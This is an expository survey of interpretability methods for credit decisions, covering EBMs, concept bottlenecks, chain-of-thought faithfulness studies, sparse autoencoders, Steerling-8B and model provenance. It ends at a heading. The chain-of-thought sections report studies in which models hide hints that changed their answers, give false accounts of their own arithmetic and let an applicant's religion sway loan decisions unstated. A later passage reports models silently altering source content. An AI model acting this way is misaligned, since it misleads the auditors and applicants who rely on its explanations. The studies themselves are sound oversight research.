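score = base + f₁(debt share) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(credit history) + …

Each f is a curve that the developers fit to past loans. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves have only a few steps.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model with much finer curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits the method to Microsoft Research. Training starts with the same prediction for every loan. The algorithm takes one input, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the correction to that input's curve. It then does the same for the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times. In the finished model, an input's contribution is constant within each range of its values, as *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and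 Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes. A reader sees one graph per input and, for a single applicant, a list of contributions that add up exactly to the score.

Such curves cannot show that debt matters more for people with missed payments. EBMs therefore also include tables for selected pairs of inputs. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, explains that the algorithm picks the pairs that best reduce the errors left by the single-input curves. The algorithm can miss a pair if neither input predicts much alone. Pairs also make it harder to state the reasons for a refusal. If a table deducts 20 points for high debt combined with missed payments, the lender must either report the combination as one reason or divide the 20 points between the two inputs, as Shapley values do.

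Because the contribution of each input to an EBM's prediction is known, researchers can use EBMs to check post-hoc explanation methods. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, then used KernelSHAP and LIME to rank its inputs by importance. KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the true order was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest were in the true top ten.

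### What readers can find in a model

The best-known example of finding an error by reading a model comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. Using the model to send them home would have been dangerous. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they decided against using it because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

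Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to this problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model with pairwise interactions, a forerunner of today's EBMs, and it was as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which doctors could delete or change. The doctors recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, but a reader without that knowledge could have accepted the term.

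Deleting a term does not always remove its influence, because correlated inputs can carry the same information. With one cut-off for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Across five training runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Removing every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points. Adjusting the model separately for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point, but separate cut-offs for a black box worked about as well. But the EBM let the researchers see which terms involved sex, such as those combining sex with age or smoking, and record each edit.

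Correlation between inputs also makes individual curves hard to interpret. If training puts most of the weight on salary instead of the correlated bonus, the curve for bonus could be almost flat even though people with large bonuses rarely default. The curve would describe the model correctly but mislead a reader who wanted to know who repays loans.

A large model is also slow to read. An EBM with 30 inputs has 30 graphs and possibly dozens of tables, while Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. The borrower is not much affected, since her letter can list the largest contributions exactly. An auditor who wants to check the whole model is. Krishnamoorthy's solution is to cap the number of terms. On 40 datasets, the capped model's AUC was within 1.4 percentage points of that of tuned boosted trees, which add up many small decision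 trees, and it had roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one.)

### Concept bottlenecks

A scorecard assigns points to named columns such as "income", which a photograph doesn't have. A concept bottleneck model therefore works in two stages. A neural network first scores concepts named by people, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and a simpler model then uses only those scores to identify the species. Developers train the first stage on images that people have labelled with the concepts, and can train the two stages separately or together. The reader can see the concept scores and their weights, and can correct a wrong score to see whether the result changes.

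A lender could use this design to read bank statements, with concepts such as "regular salary" and "rent paid on time". The borrower could then dispute a specific concept. But the scores may carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. For example, the first stage might learn to score "regular salary" at 0.81 for applicants from one district and 0.79 for those from another. A reader would treat the two scores as the same, but the second stage can use the difference to favour one district. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) traces the discovery of leakage to 2021 research, which showed that continuous scores can carry information about the outcome or other concepts.

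*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the outcome. I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If true salary regularity removes 10% of the uncertainty about default and the model's score for salary regularity removes 15%, the leakage is 0.05.

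*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found average leakage of 0.052 in a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 in a variant called ProbCBM, in one training run each. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that people can read the decision from the concepts.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the meaning of its concepts either. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a standard bottleneck can remain accurate with enough meaningless random concepts. A better test is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), if accuracy then falls, the second stage was relying on something other than the concepts' meaning.

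Labelling is the other main drawback. CUB, a standard collection of nearly 12,000 bird photographs, has 112 labelled attributes in the version that *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) uses, so labelling every photograph fully takes about 1.3 million judgements. Volunteers can judge the colour of a wing, but a hospital would need doctors to label its scans. "Label-free" models avoid this work by having other AI models supply the concepts. However, the label-free model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* leaked strongly, so avoiding the labelling may make the explanation less reliable.

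### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that organisations should stop using black-box models with separate explanations for high-stakes decisions. In her view, an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She cites ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which approximated the tool with a simple model that used race. COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern without it.

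She also points out that if staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. A three-rule list leaves less room for such mistakes. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see the model may not realise this.

Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be wrong goes too far. It applies to a simple model meant to replicate a complex one, but a counterfactual explanation can be true without replicating the model. Rudin accepts that some applications might need a black box, but says she has not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance. She argues that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being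 able to read the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions.

Newer results on tabular data are less favourable to her. TabArena is a public leaderboard that compares methods on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a 400-point lead means winning about ten out of eleven comparisons. The first column comes from the original paper, *TabArena* (2025), and the second from *TabAbax* (2026). The set of methods changed between the two, so the gaps within each column matter more than changes along a row.

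| Method, tuned and combined unless noted | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1569 | 1957 (default settings) |
| LightGBM, a boosted-tree method | 1532 | 1411 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1254 |
| Linear model | not shown | 988 |

The October leader is a tabular foundation model. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that developers train such a model once, usually on artificial tables. A lender then gives it past loans with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new loans without further training. Each prediction also depends on which past loans the lender supplied, so there is no fixed formula for the lender's decisions.

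By these ratings, the leader would beat an EBM on about 98% of datasets, and LightGBM would beat an EBM on about 71%. Elo ignores the margin of each win, but *TabAbax* also reports how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. The gap averages 20.6% for EBMs, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for the leader. An EBM therefore performs only slightly worse than the boosted trees that many lenders use, but considerably worse than the newest models.

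Two other studies found only small gaps. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, EBMs had a slightly higher AUC than the capped model, so on average they trailed tuned boosted trees by less than 1.4 percentage points, if at all. However, 16 of the 40 datasets were artificial. On survey answers from 442,067 Americans, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM reached an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of ten models and 0.841 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Removing two questions that revealed the diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, ten times the largest difference between models. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best model, a foundation model called TabICL, needed more than 19 minutes. But TabICL rates only 1303 on the October leaderboard, so nearly matching it does not show that an EBM can match the current leaders.

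Results also vary greatly between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had a macro F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.701 on one dataset, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had 0.716. On another dataset, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were slightly ahead at classification, but the researchers found no stable ranking and could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would perform best. A lender therefore has to test several methods on its own loan data.

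For images, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that restricting a model to concepts often makes it less accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports 69.77% accuracy for one such model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best unrestricted classifiers exceed 90%, but they are much larger, so the restriction explains only part of the difference. Developers can recover accuracy by adding unnamed signals that bypass the concepts, but then people can no longer read the whole decision. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises concept scores for carrying unnecessary information. On three image benchmarks, this reduced leakage and closed much of the accuracy gap.

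There is less evidence for text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model with a concept bottleneck performed nearly as well as a black-box model on standard tasks such as classifying reviews and news stories. Those tasks are easier than judging a borrower from a year of bank statements.

### Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

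Staff can see the exact reasons for a readable model's decisions and which facts it leaves out. Experts can also find and remove a dangerous pattern before anyone relies on it. A black box may be more accurate, which also benefits borrowers if it wrongly refuses fewer of them. It can also be cheaper to develop. Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computing time and expert work, but she considers this worthwhile when decisions have serious consequences.

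Rudin proposes two legal rules. The stricter rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce because a regulator would not have to prove that an equally accurate readable model exists. It would still make every developer try to build one.

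An organisation can apply a similar rule itself. It should decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for exact reasons behind the model's decisions, then train a readable model and a black box on the same data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with a margin of 0.005 in AUC. If the readable model falls within the margin, the organisation should use it. If not, the organisation should first try to improve the data and the readable model. It should choose the black box only if the gap remains and the black box's explanations pass the tests of faithfulness and stability.

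The gain in accuracy needed to justify a black box over a readable model should depend on how much harm errors cause. If 300 of 10,000 approved borrowers default under a scorecard and 290 under a black box, ten fewer defaults are a weak reason to give every refused applicant a less certain explanation. A hospital might reasonably choose a black box if it found five more cancers in every 1,000 scans and a doctor could check each finding on the image.

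## Explaining what a language model did

Scorecards and additive models work on tables, but much of the evidence about a borrower is text, such as payslips, bank statements and letters from employers. A large language model can process these documents, but it calculates each token (a word or part of a word) in turn using billions of parameters, so people cannot see why it produced an output just by inspecting it. If it recommends refusing a loan, staff can ask it for a written explanation or use software to examine its internal calculations. The lender can also choose a model built to expose part of its calculation, or use a model only to collect facts and then make the decision with a rule that people can read.

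### Whether written reasoning reveals what changed an answer

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models do this at length, usually in a separate "thinking" text. Although a chain of thought reads like an explanation, it can leave out something that influenced the model, because training mostly rewards correct answers.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in a question. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint if it changes the answer. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the choices in sample questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions but gave other reasons. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

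Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave reasoning models six kinds of hint, such as a professor's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is no sign that the model has disclosed what influenced it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

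*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. In 41,832 runs on 498 multiple-choice questions, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in as few as 39.7% of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and as many as 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often, at 35.5%, when the hint claimed they had previously given a certain answer. The exact rates depend on the judging method. Three methods applied to the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, which is still much less than the gap between the best and worst models.

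The thinking text reveals more than the answer does. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

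One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned a hint in its answers, but its thinking text did in 93.0% of cases. The word search behind these figures was crude, since it missed paraphrases and counted any use of a word like "pattern" as an acknowledgement. Some answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. But the difference between the two texts is too large for these problems to explain, so a lender that keeps only the answer would lose much of the evidence.

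In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in more realistic settings than exams with planted hints, including decisions on 2,500 invented loan applications. One language model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, software then wrote two versions of each application, one with it and one without, and the tested model decided on both. The researchers flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would and the model cited it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

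Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debt as insurmountable when it refused one applicant and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, and the refused applicant would find her debt figures correct if she checked them.

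The influence is small for any one person, but it would add about 370 approvals per 10,000 applications. In a hiring task, the same researchers found shifts of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points for gender and race in several of the seven models, mostly in favour of women and of applicants with Black-sounding names. The models in all these experiments are older than the leading models of late 2026, so a lender has to test the version it uses.

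### Using written reasoning in an audit

Written reasoning can help reveal a fault in a system but can't show that the system has none. For example, if a chain of thought mentions the applicant's religion, an auditor has good reason to investigate. The auditor learns very little from the absence of such a mention, because the model may have used religion anyway.

The model's explanation also suggests what to test. If the model writes that the two missed payments were decisive, the tester can remove them from the documents and run the same model version again. Language models can answer differently each time, so the tester should compare many runs. If the model refuses the loan in 45 of 50 runs with the missed payments and in 43 of 50 without them, the stated reason explains almost nothing about the refusals.

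Some researchers trust a model's written reasoning more when the model cannot solve the problem without writing out the steps, as in a long calculation. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the text may still omit some of what influenced the answer. A model may not need written steps to approve or reject a loan, so it could decide first and justify the decision afterwards.

Regulation B requires a US lender to give the real reasons for denying credit, but a model's own account may not contain them. The lender would have to verify each reason before sending it to the applicant. It should also store the model's thinking text, which can be difficult because some AI companies give customers only a summary.

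### Features inside a trained model

Analysts can examine a model's internal state instead of asking the model for an explanation. This state is a list of numbers for each token, which the model updates at every layer. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304 numbers per token. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things. The common theory is that the model stores more ideas than it has numbers by representing each idea as a direction, a particular combination of many numbers.

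A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second, smaller network that analysts train on the internal states of a finished model to approximate each state as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the internal state, each d is a learned direction, and each z measures how active that direction is. Training penalises both a poor approximation and a large number of active directions, so nearly every z is zero for any one token. Analysts then name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it. They have found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, among many others.

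An active "late payment" feature would show that the model has registered late payments in the borrower's file, but not that it used them in its recommendation. To find out, analysts have to change the feature and see whether the recommendation changes.

An attribution graph estimates how a model's features influence one another between the input and the output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of readable features, add error terms for what the substitute gets wrong, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

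The researchers also found that the model gave a false explanation of its own arithmetic. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

These graphs cover only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs do not explain why the model draws on particular earlier tokens at each step. Reading one graph took hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a year of bank statements contains thousands of words.

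The features may also not be real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether four types of autoencoder could find the directions in artificial internal states built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred much more often than others, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. They found mostly the common directions, so they would probably miss a rare factor that decides a few applications.

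The researchers then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near random values. In an automated test of how well short descriptions capture the features, the restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

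One of these baselines was only partly random, because its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one, which leaves considerable room for learning. For this reason, the experiment does not prove that trained features are meaningless, but it shows that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that they are meaningful. An auditor should therefore treat a named feature as a hypothesis to check on the case in question.

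### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs tried to avoid this uncertainty by choosing the concepts before training. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learned from about 1.35 trillion tokens of text, most of which already had concept labels.

No existing list of concepts was large enough for this, so Madsen and colleagues built a labelling system called Atlas. A language model first tagged 44 million short pieces of text from 6.6 million documents, which produced 14 million different tags after duplicates were removed. Software grouped these tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the remaining clusters. The final library has 33,732 concepts, from broad topics to narrow technical ones. A smaller model trained on these results then labelled the full collection of about 11 billion pieces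 of text.

The team also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine participants saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated how well the names fit. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Atlas's names were therefore about as good as human ones, but some of the concepts were unclear.

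Steerling's concept layer sits between the main network and the output. It splits the internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the active named concepts, each a direction multiplied by its activation. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered without labels. The residual ε is everything left over. For each token, the final version uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

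A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. In Steerling the logit for a token y is

logit(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Because the formula contains only sums and multiplications, analysts can divide k and u further and get an exact contribution from each concept.

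Suppose the lender asks for a recommendation on the loan, and the next token will be either "refuse" or "approve". All the figures here are invented.

| Component | Activation | Contribution to "refuse" | Contribution to "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments (named) | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Household debt (named) | 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Steady employment (named) | 0.8 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Discovered concept without a label | 0.6 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
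| Residual | – | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| **Logit** | | **3.4** | **2.4** |

If "refuse" and "approve" are the only two options, a lead of 1.0 gives "refuse" a probability of 73%. Without the late-payments concept, the logits would be 1.6 for "refuse" and 3.3 for "approve", and "approve" would have a probability of about 85%. We can calculate this without running the model again.

Analysts can also check which words in the application affected the model's output. Because Steerling trained on masked text, a missing word is a normal input for it, so Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. However, the method also runs the model on blends of the mask and the actual word, which never occurred in training. A simpler check is to mask the line about missed payments and run the model again.

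### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model at many sizes, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer makes predictions slightly worse by a fixed amount that does not grow with scale. The smallest models complicate this conclusion because the concept library is the same size in every model, taking up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a disadvantage and makes progress with scale look faster than it probably is. Still, a forecast based on the small models put Steerling's loss (a measure of prediction error) at 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72.

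The four interpretability measures also improved with scale. For example, the larger models detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. Computing power explained only 49–75% of the differences between models on these measures, so this trend is less certain than the one for loss.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues estimate that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The six models' averages range from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times Steerling's compute. The models were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

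A lender would need the version trained to follow instructions, which compares less well with its peers. It averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five peers average 45.4% and the best of them scores 55.4%. All six are small, older models, far less capable than today's leading ones.

### Whether the concepts explain the output

In Guide Labs' model, the logit is exactly the sum of the concept contributions and the residual. Guide Labs can cite this in response to critics who suspect that training on concept labels only makes a model look interpretable. Their concern is that the concept activations might match the labels well while other parts of the model produce the output.

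This answer is true but weaker than it sounds. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) reduces Steerling's design to about 30 lines of code. In that code, the model subtracts the concepts from its internal state to get the residual, then adds them back, so the output layer receives the original state unchanged. The sum would be just as exact with meaningless concepts, because the residual would make up the difference. For the same reason, changing a concept's activation has no effect if the software recalculates the residual afterwards.

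The size of the residual and the effect of removing it are better evidence that the model's output really depends on the concept layer. During training, Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual so that the model would not depend on it. In the finished instruction-following version, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the logit's size on average. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

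However, the 89% includes the discovered concepts, which had no human labels in training. In the invented example, the same measure gives 88% for the whole layer but 62% for the named concepts. Instruction training also raised the measure of overlap between named and discovered concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, so a discovered concept may carry some of the information that a named one appears to describe.

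Experiments with steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output, also give mixed evidence. After the main training, about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, stayed inactive however strongly the researchers pushed them, though extra training for this purpose helped. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concept control reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The method included copying in the concept pattern of a refusal, so the result shows that concepts can control the output but doesn't show that they correctly explain any particular response. The company writes that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

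A bigger problem for the borrower is that the account covers only the last step. It shows that "late payments" had an activation of 0.9, but nobody can read how the main network calculated that number. The table correctly predicts what happens if an analyst deletes the concept at the last layer. But the borrower cares about what would happen if a creditor withdrew its report of the missed payments. The table can't predict that, because the whole network would process a different application and every activation might change.

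Most of the concepts are also topics, so a sentence that says the borrower has never paid late could activate the same concept as one that says the borrower has. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They promise reliable answers to specified questions, not an understanding of every part of the network, and describe their concept library and layer as first attempts. For a refusal letter, Steerling's decomposition is a better source of hypotheses than a chain of thought, but the lender would still have to test each reason by changing the application.

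### Other readable designs

Weight-sparse transformers address what Steerling leaves unexplained. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models, and each of its units normally connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which almost all of these connections were zero. They removed every unit that a given task did not need, which left circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which decided whether to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with a single or a double quotation mark, was small enough for a person to follow from the opening mark to the closing one.

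The researchers deleted the circuits, which ruined performance on the task and confirmed that the model relied on them. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. The tasks were also far simpler than judging a loan application, and a circuit for that might be too large to understand.

Madsen and colleagues mention two other designs that are readable near the output. Backpack models give each word several fixed meanings and build predictions from a weighted sum of them. PRISM (2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Readers see which examples the prediction resembles, rather than named concepts. These models are much smaller than Steerling, and both leave the choice of weights to a network that people can't read.

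### Letting a readable rule decide

A lender does not need to understand the whole language model if the model does not make the decision. Lyu and colleagues followed this principle in Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and ordinary software runs it. People can check how the program reached its answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Young notes that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions, which nobody can translate into code, but most lending rules are easy to write as code.

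In the loan case, the model could read the borrower's documents and fill in a fixed form, quoting the passage that supports each fact. Software would calculate the debt share and apply the scorecard from the previous section, which starts at 560 points and approves loans at 530.

| Fact | Extracted value | Source passage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,400 a month | Net pay on the latest payslip | +15 |
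| Debt payments | €1,104 a month, or 46% of income | Three standing orders on the bank statement | −25 |
| Missed payments | Two in the last year | Two entries marked "late" in the credit report | −40 |
| Credit history | 14 months | Opening date of the oldest account in the report | −10 |

The borrower scores 500 and the lender refuses the loan. The explanation is exact from the completed form onwards. The lender can list the points lost on each fact and say what would have led to approval. The borrower can check each fact against the passage it came from and use the scorecard to work out how correcting a mistake would change her score.

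The form also blocks many hidden influences. If her bank statement shows donations to a mosque, they could affect the recommendation of a language model that decides directly, even if the model doesn't mention them. The scorecard receives only the four extracted facts, so her religion could influence the result only by changing one of them. The lender can test for this with Arcuschin and colleagues' method, by adding and removing the donations and checking that the form stays the same.

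This protection depends on which fields the form contains. Amounts, dates and counts leave little room for hidden judgements. With a field such as "financial responsibility, from 1 to 10", the language model would again be making the decision, even though the scorecard would make it look readable.

Nobody can fully explain how the model fills in the form. It might count a payment as missed because a direct debit failed on Monday, even though the bank collected the money on Tuesday. The quoted passage would help a person notice that mistake. Omissions are harder to find because they have no passage to check. If the model overlooks €300 a month from a second job, the form will show a debt share of 46% instead of 41%, and only someone who knows about the job will notice the omission.

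Models can also misreport a document after reasoning that they should depart from it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled sources with content they tended to override, and classified 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's chains of thought as arguing that the source was wrong and then producing an output that did not match it. GPT-4o more often changed the content without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 followed the source in 81.3% of cases. Payslips are less controversial than the social and safety topics that caused Claude the most trouble, so such errors should be rarer in lending, but the lender still has to measure them.

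Software can easily reject any quotation that does not appear word for word in the document, and any amount that does not appear in the quotation. To find the remaining errors, employees can fill in the form themselves for a few hundred past applications and compare their answers with the model's. They should count overlooked facts separately from misread ones, because the borrower is less likely to notice that a fact was overlooked.

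The main drawback is that the rule ignores any information not entered on the form. A letter explaining that the borrower missed two payments while in hospital would not affect her score. The lender could add a field for illness, or have an employee read such letters and record any decision to override the scorecard. The lender should also compare this system's accuracy on past loans with that of a language model that decides directly, and apply the same margin it would use for any other black box.

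Even a language model that extracted every detail correctly would pass on a creditor's false report of a missed payment, so the lender still needs provenance records for the documents themselves.

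## Recording where data and models came from

An investigator can trace a wrongly recorded missed payment to its source only if someone kept records at every stage between the creditor's report and the lender's decision. The same records let the investigator work forwards from an error to the models and people it affected.

### From a source file to a signed model

When a file arrives, the lender gives the source an identifier and records who supplied the file, which licence or contract covers it, when the supplier collected the data and, for personal data, the legal basis for using them, such as consent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also proposes recording how the supplier collected the data.

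The collection date matters because permissions change. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training data, studied C4, a widely used collection of web text. Its paper *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that website owners had fully restricted more than 28% of C4's most actively maintained, critical sources within a single year. Someone who checks a site's terms today may therefore be wrong about whether they allowed a copy made in 2022.

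Next, the lender computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its entire contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 digits and letters, and changing one missed-payment entry from 1 to 0 produces a completely different code. Anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation to check that it is the same file. But a hash cannot show what changed or restore a deleted file.

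Credit data are hard to fingerprint with a hash because creditors update them constantly. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, advises publishers not to give a hash for a file that is still changing, and to keep the same version number when they only add newer data. A lender that records only "payment data, version 3" therefore cannot tell later what the data contained on the day of training. It has to freeze a copy, hash it and train on that copy.

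The lender then records each filter, merge and labelling step, with the hashes of the input and output files, the code version and the person responsible. Suppose a filter cuts 430,000 credit files to 400,000 by removing everyone with less than six months of credit history. If the model later scores such people oddly, an analyst can see from the record that the model was not trained on any of them. For a merge, the record should include the matching rule, because matching people by name and date of birth causes different mistakes from matching them by customer number. For labels, the record should define "default", since one lender may count a loan as defaulted after 30 days and another after 90.

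After training, the lender writes a record that links the model to the data, code and settings used to produce it. The record contains the hashes of the dataset and the model file, the code version and the settings, including the random seed. Ojewale and colleagues also want it to include the test results and the approval for release. If the lender adapted a base model (a general model from another company), the record should give that model's exact version, where the lender obtained it and any restrictions on its use.

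Nobody can calculate a model's hash from the hash of its training data, so this record is only the lender's statement. An auditor can test it by retraining the model from the inputs it lists. Retraining a scorecard takes minutes and should give the same points, but retraining a large language model could cost millions, and small differences in hardware can change the result.

The last step is to sign the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Users check the signature, then hash their own copies and compare the results with the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF),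 an industry group. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the company has used the format since March 2025 for all its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but gives no information about what happened earlier. OpenSSF warns that nothing on public hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. Signing during upload does not solve this, because if an attacker altered the model between training and upload, the altered version would get a valid signature. The lender should sign both the model and its training record as soon as training ends.

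### The PROV model

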